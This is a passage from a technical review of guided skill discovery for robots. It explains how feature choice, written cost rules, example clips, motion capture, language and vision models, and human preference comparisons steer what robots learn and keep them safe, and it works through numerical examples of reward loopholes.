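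In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli and Santucci (2025) biased an existing learning system towards goals that resemble those its user had previously rewarded. They tested it in a grid world and on a real robot. The bias helped the agent earn more of the rewards its user cared about, especially when there were many distracting goals, and the agent could still explore on its own.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper, surrounded by objects, some relevant to the user's purpose and some not. As Baldassarre (2025) explained in *Open-Ended Learning Robots*, the user states the purpose aloud, and a language model and a vision system identify the objects relevant to it. The program then adjusts the intrinsic reward and steers exploration towards those objects.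 In two simulated settings, the robot succeeded more often than other open-ended learners on new tasks that fitted the purpose.

This research answers the reasonable part of the objection, because a user can state a purpose without predicting every skill that might serve it. But a relevant object can still be dangerous. A kitchen knife is highly relevant to a robot meant to help with cooking, so this kind of bias would encourage the robot to practise with it. Keeping people safe during practice requires further information, such as a stated purpose of avoiding injury and a way to recognise behaviour that risks it.

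### When to filter, write rules or ask people

The team should first consider whether a mistake could cause damage, because none of the three options prevents the first accident by itself. If a mistake could injure someone or break something expensive, the team should train in simulation or block dangerous actions. A person can block them if the robot moves slowly enough and a last-moment correction would avert the harm. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the person could stop watching once a program has stored every catastrophic action. That works for a short list of actions, but a real robot can fall in too many ways to list, so the program also needs a classifier that recognises cases it has never seen. In the game Road Runner, the agent found situations that such a classifier misjudged.

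Filtering is enough if training does no damage and the unguided repertoire already contains good skills for the expected tasks. The team can check this by training once without guidance and watching a random sample of the skills. If the skill codes are continuous, the team should keep a list of the codes it has watched and approved, because a nearby code may produce a different behaviour.

If bad skills are common or the reward favours them, fixed guidance is enough as long as someone can describe in advance how good and bad skills differ. To test a written rule, the team can apply it to a few hundred random clips and ask a person to label the same clips without seeing the rule's results. If the person and the rule nearly always agree, feedback during training would add little. If they disagree and the person can explain why, the team can correct the rule. The team should repeat the test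 on clips from later in training, when the robot can do things it couldn't do before.

People need to answer during training if they keep disagreeing with the rule and can't say how to fix it, or if new faults keep appearing and restarting each time would use too many resources. The humanoid that carries a glass of water on its back probably needs this feedback, because there are many awkward ways to carry a glass and a person recognises most of them immediately. Even then, the team should write down the limits it already knows, such as the maximum torque for each motor, and ask people only about faults it can't put into a rule.

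## Guidance fixed before training begins

A team that can describe good behaviour in advance can put the description into the training program once and then let the robot practise with nobody watching. Researchers have used lists of sensor readings, written rules, video clips, recordings of human movement and plain sentences as descriptions. None of these covers hazards that nobody foresaw, but they differ considerably in how much work they take to prepare and in how they fail.

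### Choosing which readings count

The simplest guidance is to measure diversity in only some of the robot's sensor readings, such as its position on the floor. The experiment by Cui and colleagues used the robot's velocities. Restricting the readings takes a line of code and some knowledge of the robot.

Grillotti and colleagues make the chosen readings, written $\phi$, part of the definition of a skill. In their method, URSA, the code is the average that the readings should have while the robot carries out the skill:

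$$z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose $\phi$ records which of a quadruped's four feet are touching the ground. The code (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) then specifies a gait in which the left feet are on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which might look like a limp.

In one experiment, $\phi$ was the robot's forward speed and turning rate, so an operator could use the code as a steering command. The repertoire covered a wide range of both. The robot followed commands less accurately at higher speeds, especially forwards, probably because it could reach some speeds briefly but not hold them for a whole skill.

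In another experiment, a network learned $\phi$ by compressing the joint angles and torso height into two numbers. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as much of the space of average joint angles as the skills from two other methods. A large gap was to be expected, because one of those methods learns a single skill and the other learned eight, while URSA's target was 512.

Even when $\phi$ is learned, someone must still choose which readings the network compresses. Grillotti and colleagues warn that leaving out the rear leg joints would probably make the rear legs move in less varied ways, and the robot would cope less well when one of them broke. They also say it is hard to predict which readings will suit a given task.

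Choosing readings controls what varies, but it doesn't separate good values from bad ones. A fixed choice can also be wrong for part of a task. Suppose a robot arm should learn to push a cube. If only the cube's position counts, the arm scores nothing until it happens to touch the cube. If the arm's own position counts too, it can score well by moving around without touching the cube.

### Writing a rule into the objective

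A written rule can specify which situations are bad. An early example is *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Sunin Kim and others, 2023). According to *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025), the method adds a predefined function to a mutual-information objective and works only with sensor readings, not camera images.

URSA shows in more detail how such a rule can enter the training. The user supplies a cost function $c(s)$ that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For each skill, the robot then tries to solve

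$$\text{maximise } V(s,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert (1-\gamma)\,\psi(s,z) - z \rVert \leq \delta \quad \text{and} \quad C(s,z) \leq 0$$

$V$ is the expected sum of the robot's future rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. URSA has a hand-written reward for moving forwards. $\psi$ is the discounted sum of the future readings, so $(1-\gamma)\psi$ is their average, and the first constraint keeps this average within $\delta$ of the code. $C$ is the expected discounted sum of future costs.

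To train the policy, Grillotti and colleagues combine the three aims into one quantity. Writing $d$ for the distance in the first constraint, it is

$$J = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\,V \;-\; \lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\,(d-\delta) \;-\; \lambda_2\, C$$

During training, two networks adjust the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between 0 and 1 for each state and skill. When a skill looks unsafe, $\lambda_2$ rises towards 1 and only the cost matters. Once the skill is safe, $\lambda_2$ falls and the robot works on matching the code. The reward counts fully only when both constraints hold.

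For the real quadruped, the rule was that an uprightness score $u$ had to stay above 0.7, with a cost of

$$c = 0.7 - u$$

This version lets a skill satisfy $C \leq 0$ even if the robot occasionally falls. Suppose $u$ is 1 when the robot stands straight and 0 when it has fallen over. Each upright step then has a cost of −0.3 and each fallen step has a cost of 0.7, so seven upright steps cancel three fallen ones (ignoring the discount). In the steering experiment, the cost could never go below zero, so safe steps could not cancel unsafe ones. As a second safeguard, URSA draws its codes from a store of 4,096 past readings and never adds a reading taken in an unsafe state.

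Neither safeguard blocks an action, so the robot can still fall while learning what leads to a fall. The experiments measured variety and recovery from damage but did not count falls. URSA did better than the other methods on five of the nine kinds of damage tested in simulation and three of the five tested on the real robot.

The main difficulty with a written rule is getting its numbers right. URSA's reward multiplied forward speed by 5 and subtracted half the sideways speed, so a robot moving diagonally lost just a tenth of what it earned for going forwards. Grillotti and colleagues report that the robot's learned skills tended to veer off a straight line, which they attribute to these weights.

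Rules about where an agent may go seem easier to write than rules about how it should move. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim and colleagues gave METRA hand-written rules to compare with their own method, which learns from videos. When the left half of the world was hazardous, a rule that gave 1 on the safe side and 0 on the hazardous side worked better than learning from videos. To get Half-Cheetah to run without flipping, they tried a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. This worked poorly, apparently because Half-Cheetah's early attempts to move often tipped it far enough to incur the penalty. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with camera images, Half-Cheetah rarely flipped, but it had hardly learned to move.

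### Showing wanted and unwanted clips

Many people who couldn't write a formula for running could pick out a video of it. Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, starts from a few clips of wanted behaviour and a few of unwanted behaviour. It splits each clip into pairs of neighbouring frames and trains a classifier, $\hat{p}(s,s')$, to give pairs from wanted clips a value near 1 and pairs from unwanted clips a value near 0. The classifier then stays fixed and multiplies METRA's reward:

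$$r = \hat{p}(s,s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

Here $\phi$ is again METRA's learned map of states. A step keeps most of its reward if it looks like the wanted clips and loses most of it if it looks like the unwanted ones. The robot still has to travel in the direction of its code, so it doesn't just copy the clips.

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues used four clips of each kind. The clips of a running quadruped showed only a few directions, but the trained robot ran upright in all of them, while METRA's robot mostly rolled. One clip of each kind was enough for it to start running. The unwanted clips were also important. When the researchers kept the classifier's value from falling below 0.5, so that it could favour good steps but hardly discourage bad ones, the robot got worse at first and took much longer to learn.

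They also added the classifier to HILP, a method related to METRA that learns from existing recordings. Across 16 tasks and two sets of recordings, the classifier raised the average score in 26 of the 32 cases. The wanted clips showed the same tasks that the test measured, so these gains are only weak evidence that the classifier would help with tasks nobody had thought of.

Eight clips is a small number, but making them takes most of the work. For the locomotion tests, Kim and colleagues got the wanted clips by training an expert for over two million steps on the true task reward, so someone had to write the reward that the clips were supposed to replace. For a real robot, the clips could come from a person steering it or from an older controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that clips from the robot's own setting are often hard to get. They suggest learning from ordinary videos instead,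 but they did not test this.

A classifier can also learn the wrong difference between clips. METRA needs a floor with graded colours to learn varied skills from camera images, because otherwise nothing in the picture shows where the robot is. But the classifier can use the floor colour to tell the clips apart and ignore the robot's posture. Kim and colleagues knew this, so they used a plain floor and gave the agent exact sensor readings in their posture tests. When Yang and colleagues removed these aids, their version of the classifier was more than 97% accurate on its clips but gave high scores to bad postures it had not seen before, and the runner flipped in more than 35% of episodes.

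### Learning from recordings of human movement

Large collections of examples of desired behaviour already exist for humanoid robots. Film and game studios record actors with motion capture, which tracks the positions of their limbs, and researchers have gathered many of these recordings. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used one such collection, AMASS, to guide a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo.

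The underlying method learns two networks, $F$ and $B$. For a robot that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows code $z$, the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$ estimates how much of its future it will spend near $s'$, relative to how common that state is in the training data. A user who later writes a reward $r$ can turn it into a code by averaging over $n$ stored states:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

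If the reward is for raised hands, states with raised hands get the most weight in the average, and the policy with that code should raise the robot's hands without further training.

With unlimited network capacity and complete data, this would give the best policy for every possible reward. Real networks can represent only some rewards, and little in the method guides which ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues write that the method tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

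They use the recordings to steer the choice. A discriminator $D(s,z)$ learns to tell states in the recordings from states that the robot produces, and the robot receives an extra reward of

$$\log \frac{D(s,z)}{1-D(s,z)}$$

This is 0 when the discriminator considers a recording and the robot equally likely sources of the state. It is about 1.39 when the discriminator assigns 80% probability to the recording, and about −1.39 when it assigns 80% to the robot. The discriminator also receives the code. Each recording has its own code, the average of $B$ over its frames, so when the robot gets a code, it has to move like that particular recording and not just like a person.

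AMASS includes no labels, and Tirinzoni and colleagues did not select good movements by hand. Their humanoid followed motions, reached poses and maximised new rewards about as well as methods trained separately for each task. They describe its movements as human-like, but this is a judgement about style, and a robot that walks naturally can still enter a prohibited area.

*BFM-Zero*, the successor that runs on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, used 40 recordings, each several minutes long and adapted to the robot's body. Its policy maximises

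$$F^\top z + \lambda_D Q_D + \lambda_R Q_R$$

The first term rewards doing the task, and the second rewards resembling the recordings. The third is a sum of hand-written penalties, such as one for pushing a joint to its limit, which could damage the robot. The robot could not have learned to avoid this from the recordings, because an actor's movements contain no information about a robot's motors.

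Preparing the system for real hardware reduced its performance. In simulation, an idealised version with complete information and fixed physics scored an average of 299.3 on reward tasks. The version meant for the robot relied only on the robot's own sensors and trained with varying friction, masses and disturbances. It scored 221.9, and 207.3 in a second simulator. Its error on poses from AMASS, a collection it had not trained on, was a third higher than on poses from its training collection, but it followed whole motions from AMASS slightly more accurately.

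The recordings cost little if someone else has already made them, but they don't suit robots without a human shape. Even with a humanoid, they bias it toward human ways of moving over others that might suit its joints better. *OMG* (2026), which describes a system that turns speech, sound and human motion into robot movements, notes that such models mainly learn motions close to the level of individual motor commands. They are therefore a poor source of knowledge about which rooms to enter or which objects to leave alone.

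### Describing behaviour in words

A language model has some of that knowledge from human writing, and several methods try to use it. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, had GPT-4 Turbo write a short description of each state. A second network turned each description into a list of numbers, $e(s)$, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. The distance between two states is then

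$$d_{\text{lang}}(s,s') = 1 - \cos\left(e(s), e(s')\right)$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical descriptions. The rest works like METRA, except that a step can't cover more ground in the learned space than $d_{\text{lang}}$ allows. The robot earns little for a movement that leaves the description unchanged.

This avoids the problem of the arm and the cube. The model was prompted to describe the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then only the cube's position. The arm could therefore earn reward first by approaching the cube and then by pushing it. Across 200 random skills, it moved the cube half a metre on average, five times as far as the next best method.

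However, the other methods received all the sensor readings with no hint about which ones mattered, while the prompt told the language model exactly what to describe at each stage. The experiment shows that this hint was valuable. A programmer could have given LSD or METRA the same hint in a few lines of code, and without testing them that way, we can't tell how much the language model added.

The same doubt applies to the test in which Ant had to stay in the northern half of a plane. The prompt defined north as any position where the second coordinate was zero or more. The model had to state the robot's position when it was in the north, and otherwise write only that the robot was in the southern area. All southern positions then had the same description, so moving around there earned nothing. The robot kept mostly to the north, but a person had decided that the south was off limits and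 had written down where it began. In later navigation tests, Rho and colleagues also ended an episode whenever the robot's body dropped below 0.31 metres, and they think this rule encouraged the robot to walk instead of roll.

In one demonstration the language model contributed more. The table held four objects, and the robot learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. The user had to choose edibility as the criterion, but the model could identify which objects were edible.

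The method requires exact readings that a program can put into sentences. Someone also has to write a careful prompt for each robot and purpose. Querying a large model at every step would be expensive, so Rho and colleagues rounded the states so they could reuse earlier answers.

### The cheetah that rolled

Yang and colleagues used such models to score states instead of describing them. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score for the state $s'$ that the robot has just reached:

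$$r = f(s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

The score $f$ is 1 for a desirable state and a smaller number $\alpha$, usually 0, for an undesirable one. There are two ways to obtain it.

When the robot has exact readings, the user describes them to ChatGPT or Claude and asks for a short Python function. For Half-Cheetah, the user asked for a function that checks whether the robot had flipped over. The model chose the right reading, the angle of the body, and set the threshold at 90 degrees, the same rule that Luan and colleagues had written by hand. The function then runs without further queries to the model.

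When the robot has only camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The user writes one sentence for the desirable case and one for the undesirable case. A picture scores 1 if it matches the first sentence better. For the runner, the sentences described a simulated two-legged robot that "stands normally" or "flips over".

METRA taught the runner to roll because rolling and running can earn the same reward. Suppose each covers one unit per step in the learned space, and a rolling runner is upside down for 40 of every 100 steps. Under METRA, both earn 100 per 100 steps. Rolling earns only 60 with $\alpha = 0$, 80 with $\alpha = 0.5$, and 92 with $\alpha = 0.8$, so it loses less reward as $\alpha$ rises. In the experiments, higher values of $\alpha$ led to more flips.

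With exact readings, METRA's runner rolled about half the time or more, while FoG's learned not to roll. With camera images, METRA's runner flipped in over 70% of episodes. FoG's runner had the lowest flip rate of the seven methods tested and visited about as many places as METRA's, but FoG took about one and a half times as long to train.

The score worked only when combined with METRA's reward. When Yang and colleagues trained a runner on the score alone, it settled into a fixed posture. CLIP's scores followed the right trend over an episode but fluctuated a good deal from one frame to the next.

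A score of 0 can also be too harsh. With $\alpha = 0$, a quadruped that was supposed to stop flipping mostly stayed near its starting point and still flipped in just under 20% of episodes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it explored much more and didn't flip at all. With $\alpha = 0$, its clumsy early attempts had probably earned too little for it to learn from them.

Following two instructions at once was harder still. When Yang and colleagues told the runner to avoid flipping and to keep out of the area on the right, it stopped flipping but went to the right anyway. In other attempts with several instructions, it sometimes didn't learn to move at all. This is a serious limitation because a real robot would need to follow many instructions together.

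The users marked a hazard for CLIP by describing the colour of the floor on each side, because a picture of the runner doesn't show which way is left. The runner then tended to stay on the safe side, but a hand-written rule kept it there more reliably.

FoG is most useful for behaviour that is hard to put into a formula. Yang and colleagues used it to train a "twisted" humanoid, then showed ten people pairs of videos. The participants picked FoG's humanoid as the more twisted one 90% of the time. When the aim was a running posture for a humanoid held up by a string, they preferred FoG's version 70% of the time. These results show that CLIP's associations with these words roughly match people's, but the participants weren't asked whether a twisted humanoid was desirable.

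### Whether a model can replace people's judgement

A model can replace a great deal of human effort. In the camera version of Half-Cheetah, FoG trained for 2,000 rounds and scored every other frame of each 200-step episode. If each round had eight episodes, as in Kim and colleagues' settings for METRA, FoG scored 1.6 million frames. A person spending one second on each would need nearly 450 hours.

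In these experiments, people still decided what counted as bad. They chose to forbid flipping, drew the line between north and south, and picked edibility as the criterion. They used the models for narrower questions, such as whether the robot in a picture was upside down. Someone who wanted a robot to do backflips would only need to swap the two sentences given to CLIP.

A team could go further and ask a model whether a behaviour is desirable. The answer would depend on the text and images people had produced that ended up in the model's training data, and on any later training by its developers. It would probably be right about a robot that knocks over a child, but the answer about a flip might depend on whether the data contained more gymnastics videos or more repair manuals. The judgement would still come from people, but they would never have seen this robot or this house, and its owner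 would have no easy way to find out what they had assumed.

Models also make mistakes, and the usual measures of a repertoire may not reveal them. Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing FoG's score at random. The more often they reversed it, the more the runner flipped, but its coverage stayed at 29 until they reversed half the scores. At that point the score carried no information, yet coverage fell only to 26.7. A team that measured only coverage could have missed that its guidance had stopped working.

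Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones, because the robot learns to exploit them during training. If a model wrongly accepts one posture in a hundred, a robot that scores higher in that posture may use it most of the time. The floor-colour classifier, for example, was nearly always right about its clips, but those clips did not include the postures that the runner later learned. When Yang and colleagues replaced the expert labels with CLIP's, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 70% and the runner flipped in half of the episodes.

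Mistakes in generated code can be easier to find because a person can read the function. The function for Half-Cheetah treats any angle beyond 90 degrees in either direction as a flip. If the simulator keeps counting past a full turn, a runner that somersaults and lands on its feet will have an angle of 360 degrees, and the function will still mark it as flipped. A programmer could spot this quickly. CLIP has no comparable line to read, so the best evidence of its mistakes comes from people looking at the clips it scored highly.

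CLIP and the GPT-4 Turbo version that Rho and colleagues used are now old. Newer models would probably misread fewer pictures, and Yang and colleagues expect FoG to improve with them. But because FoG scores one state at a time, it would miss faults that only show over several seconds, such as a robot shaking a cup, even if the model read every picture perfectly. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring sequences of states instead.

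## Turning human comparisons into a training signal

A training program needs a score for every step a robot takes, but people find it hard to score steps consistently. They find it easier to watch two short clips and pick the better one. Preference learning uses these choices to train a network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people chose. The robot then trains on those scores, so a few hundred or a few thousand choices can guide millions of steps.

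### From two clips to a reward

Later work on skill discovery builds on the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The program shows a person two clips from the robot's own experience, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. If the person declines, the program discards the pair.

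The reward model gives each step a score, and the scores in a clip add up to a total, $R$. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

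Suppose each clip has four steps. In clip 1 the robot walks slowly and scores 0.5 at every step, for a total of 2. In clip 2 it runs for three steps, scoring 1 for each, and then knocks over a vase, which scores −2, for a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73.

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, it is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. If the person calls the clips equal, the loss is the average of those two values, 0.81. This loss would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two totals were the same.

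An unexpected answer also changes the model more. The strength of the push on the two totals equals the probability the model gave to the clip the person didn't pick, which is 0.27 if they pick clip 1 and 0.73 if they pick clip 2.

Training pushes equally on the score of every step in a clip. When the person picks clip 1, training lowers the scores of all four steps in clip 2, including the three in which the robot was running harmlessly. To learn that the vase was the problem, the model needs other comparisons in which people choose clips of running with no vase. Longer clips make it harder to identify which step was the problem, but give the person more context. Christiano and colleagues found that a comparison of clips was much more informative than a comparison of single frames.

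People also make mistakes. Under the formula above, the model could assign an answer a probability close to 1, and a single mistake would then produce a large loss. If the totals differed by 10, for example, the loss for an unexpected answer would be about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the prediction of 0.73 to 0.71, caps all predictions at 0.95, and keeps the loss for one answer below 3.

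The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores. Adding 5 to both totals changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so a negative score doesn't mean that a step was harmful. The scale of the scores is uncertain too. If an annotator never makes a mistake, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between totals grow, so the size of the gaps depends partly on how long the network trains and what limits the program places on it. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to an average of zero and rescale them to a constant spread before the robot trains on them. The zero point and scale affect the skill-discovery methods discussed later, which compare the scores with a threshold or add them to another reward.

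### Comparisons before skill discovery

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks without giving the robot the real reward. With 700 answers from a person, the robot learned nearly as well as one trained on the real reward. On the Ant task, people's answers worked better than answers from a program that used the real reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The researchers also trained a one-legged hopper to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, by answering 900 comparisons themselves.

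People have to keep making comparisons as the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys.

The usual rewards for these robots include a penalty for large torques. Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a clip can't see torque.

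At the start of training, a robot twitches at random, and a person has little basis for preferring one twitch to another. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with this by letting the robot explore without a task reward before anyone answers a question. During this phase its reward is

$$r = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the robot has stored. The reward is high when the robot reaches a state unlike most of its earlier ones, so the first clips that people see show a wider range of behaviour.

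PEBBLE also reuses old experience more efficiently. Whenever the reward model changes, it recalculates the reward for each stored step, because the old rewards no longer reflect what people have said. In a test that used 1,400 answers to train a quadruped to walk, this relabelling improved the result considerably, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. The exploration phase also helped the 2017 method on two of the three walking and running robots tested.

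Most of these answers came from a program, but in some experiments the researchers answered themselves. In one of these, Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker could get the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both. This supports using comparisons, because a person who saw the first walker would have noticed the problem at once, although whoever wrote the reward had not prevented it.

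Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, were the first of these groups to apply human answers to skills. Their method extracts skills from existing recordings. They tested it on 1,202 recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, half from an expert and half from a policy that moved at random. A simulated annotator labelled about 120 of them as structured or noisy, and a classifier trained on those labels estimated how likely a person was to approve of each of the others. The method then learned ten-action skills, giving more weight to recordings with a high estimate.

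In a later stage, the annotator compared sequences of these skills to teach the robot a particular task, such as opening the microwave and then moving the kettle. The robot eventually matched a version that had expert recordings and the true reward on five of six tasks. Without the labels in the first stage, it solved none. But random flailing is easy to tell from expert work, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels would also remove skills that are competent but dangerous, such as a smooth, fast movement through where a person is standing.

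The method also needs recordings of someone behaving correctly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes this requirement and proposes learning skills from comparisons made by a crowd, whose preferences differ but may share criteria such as safety. The aim is for the robot to still meet the shared criteria when it uses the skills on a new task.

A policy can also learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the predicted preference from the policy itself. In the simplest form of this method, if the policy is twice as likely to produce the actions in clip 1 as those in clip 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is two thirds. Training on people's answers then makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred actions. For skill discovery, though, a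 reward model has a practical advantage because its scores can be combined with a reward for diversity.

### Learning skills only in preferred places

Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), which Hussonnois and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the reward model to decide where the robot should be diverse. It builds on an earlier method called EDL, which has three stages. The robot explores, a network divides the visited states among the skill codes, and each skill then learns to reach its assigned states. The reward in the last stage is

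$$r = \log q(s \mid z)$$

where $q(s \mid z)$ is high for the states assigned to code $z$.

CDP changes which states the network divides up. It rescales the predicted rewards $\hat r(s)$ to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps only the states that reach a threshold $\beta$:

$$\hat S = \{\, s : \hat r(s) \geq \beta \,\}$$

The robot can't know this preferred region at the start, because it has seen little of the room and nobody has answered any questions. The program therefore repeats four steps. It collects comparisons and updates the reward model, works out which stored states now pass the threshold, divides those states among the codes, and sends the robot out to explore with the reward

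$$r = \hat r(s) - \log \rho_z(s) + \log q(\hat s \mid z), \qquad \hat s \in \hat S$$

The first term draws the robot toward states with high predicted reward. In the second, $\rho_z(s)$ measures how often the skill visits a state, and the robot gets more reward in states the skill rarely visits. The last term sends different skills to different parts of the preferred region. New clips increasingly come from that region, so later comparisons refine the reward model there, where its accuracy matters most.

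In one test, a simulated annotator preferred positions near the top right corner of a square room, and Hussonnois and colleagues gave CDP full coverage of the room and the exact reward. CDP sent all of its skills towards that corner, while EDL spread its skills evenly over the room. This result shows that the threshold works when the scores are right, but the test involved no learning from comparisons. In a separate test, the robot had to explore for itself and learn the reward from comparisons. With CDP, it spent more time in rewarding places than with a version that used the same learned reward but did not divide the preferred region among the skills.

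The threshold $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences restrict the skills. In the room, a low $\beta$ allowed skills to end far from the corner, and a high one kept them close to it. With Half-Cheetah, where the simulated annotator preferred running backwards, a low $\beta$ gave skills that covered only short distances, and a high one gave skills that ran far but at similar speeds. Speeds varied most at an intermediate value of 0.5. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest this value for a user who wants an even spread of skills, and a higher one for a user who cares more about the task.

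A place with a value of 0.5 may still be unacceptable, because predicted rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the robot has visited five places with predicted rewards of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the program maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. Three places then pass a threshold of 0.5. If all five rewards were 10 lower, the same three would pass. This rescaling always marks some place as preferred, even if a person would reject all five. The team can only find out whether the preferred region is good enough by showing someone clips from it and asking.

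CDP also uses the reward model to choose features. As with DIAYN, a robot with many joints can satisfy the diversity reward by holding slightly different poses. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore measured diversity in the output of the reward model's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes the final score, instead of in the raw sensor readings. They reasoned that a network trained to predict people's choices has to represent whatever affects those choices. Half-Cheetah learned no relevant skills when diversity depended on the raw readings. With the hidden layer, it learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers chose velocity as the feature by hand.

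This could spare a team the work of choosing features, but training only requires the layer to represent what affected people's answers. If every clip in the comparisons showed an upright robot, the network may not have learned to represent tilt, in which case it could not distinguish skills that differ only in tilt.

### Good destinations and bad paths

In *A Toolkit for Encouraging Safe Diversity in Skill Discovery*, an outline of his doctoral research, Hussonnois (2023) wrote that by allowing diversity only in preferred regions, "we can ensure that we are not promoting undesirable skills". This is true of where skills are meant to end up, but not of how they get there.

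Suppose the preferred region is the north-east corner of a room and a hazard lies on the straight line between it and the robot. The hazard scores below $\beta$, so no skill has it as a destination. But when the skills learn to reach their destinations, their only reward is $\log q(s \mid z)$, which leaves out the reward model's scores. If this reward rises as the robot gets closer to its destination, going straight through the hazard earns high rewards sooner than going around it, which gives the robot an incentive to cross it.

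A higher threshold wouldn't fix this. It would shrink the set of destinations and leave the reward for the journey unchanged.

In 2025, Hussonnois and colleagues tested CDP in the circular room with four hazards. CDP found varied and safe destinations, but some of its skills took unwanted paths to them. They concluded that the method has to account for people's preferences at every step of a skill.

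### Adding a penalty or removing a reward

The method they built for this, HaSD, adds the learned reward to LSD's reward for distance:

$$r = \alpha\,\hat r(s,a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

The first term raises or lowers the reward for distance at each step according to people's preferences, and $\alpha$ sets how much those preferences count. Hussonnois and colleagues used 0.2 in all their experiments with a fixed $\alpha$. Following PEBBLE, they keep $\alpha$ at zero for the first part of training, which is 30,000 of a million steps in the circular room.

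The effect of $\alpha$ is easiest to see with two paths. A straight path takes ten steps and earns 1 for each, but three of the steps are in a hazard. A detour avoids the hazard and earns 8. Suppose the learned reward is −1 for each step in the hazard and 0 elsewhere. The straight path is then worth $10 - 3\alpha$, and the robot does better to take the detour when

$$10 - 3\alpha < 8, \quad \text{which means} \quad \alpha > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

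With $\alpha = 0.2$, the straight path still scores higher, 9.4 to 8. The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the learned scores, so 0.2 isn't necessarily too small in practice. If the reward model gave −5 for each hazard step, the straight path would be worth 7 and the robot would go round the hazard. Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the scores, so a value of $\alpha$ that works for one reward model may fail for another.

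The alternative is to multiply the distance reward by a weight between 0 and 1, as Yang and colleagues do with their CLIP scores. A weight of zero removes the reward from the three hazard steps, so the straight path has a total reward of 7. The table compares the two designs and adds a case in which the detour is longer and has a total reward of only 6.

| Training signal | Straight path | Short detour | Long detour |
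|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Added penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 9.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Added penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Added penalty, $\alpha = 2$ | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Weight of 0 in the hazard | 7 | 8 | 6 |

A weight of zero makes the robot avoid the hazard when the only alternative is the short detour, but not when it is the long one, because the straight path still earns 7 from its safe steps. No weight between 0 and 1 can lower that figure, since a weight can at most remove the reward for being in the hazard. An added penalty can be as large as the team likes, and here any $\alpha$ above 4/3 makes the robot take the long detour.

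For the same reason, a robot standing still in the hazard earns zero under the weighted reward, just as it would on safe floor. Under the added penalty, it loses $\alpha$ at every step until it leaves.

Multiplying can also create a reason to enter the hazard. Suppose the code points east, $\phi$ is the robot's position, and the robot has reached a wall on the east side of a room. Under the plain distance reward, going back west and then east again earns nothing overall, because the losses cancel the gains. But if a strip of hazard runs alongside the safe floor, a weight of zero also cancels the losses from moving west inside it. The robot can go four steps east on safe floor, step sideways into the hazard, return four steps west and step out again. It earns 4 for each ten-step loop and can repeat the loop until the episode ends. With an added penalty of $\alpha$ per hazard step, the same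 loop earns 0 for distance and loses $5\alpha$. (Yang and colleagues did not report such loops. They follow from the formula when $\phi$ stays fixed.)

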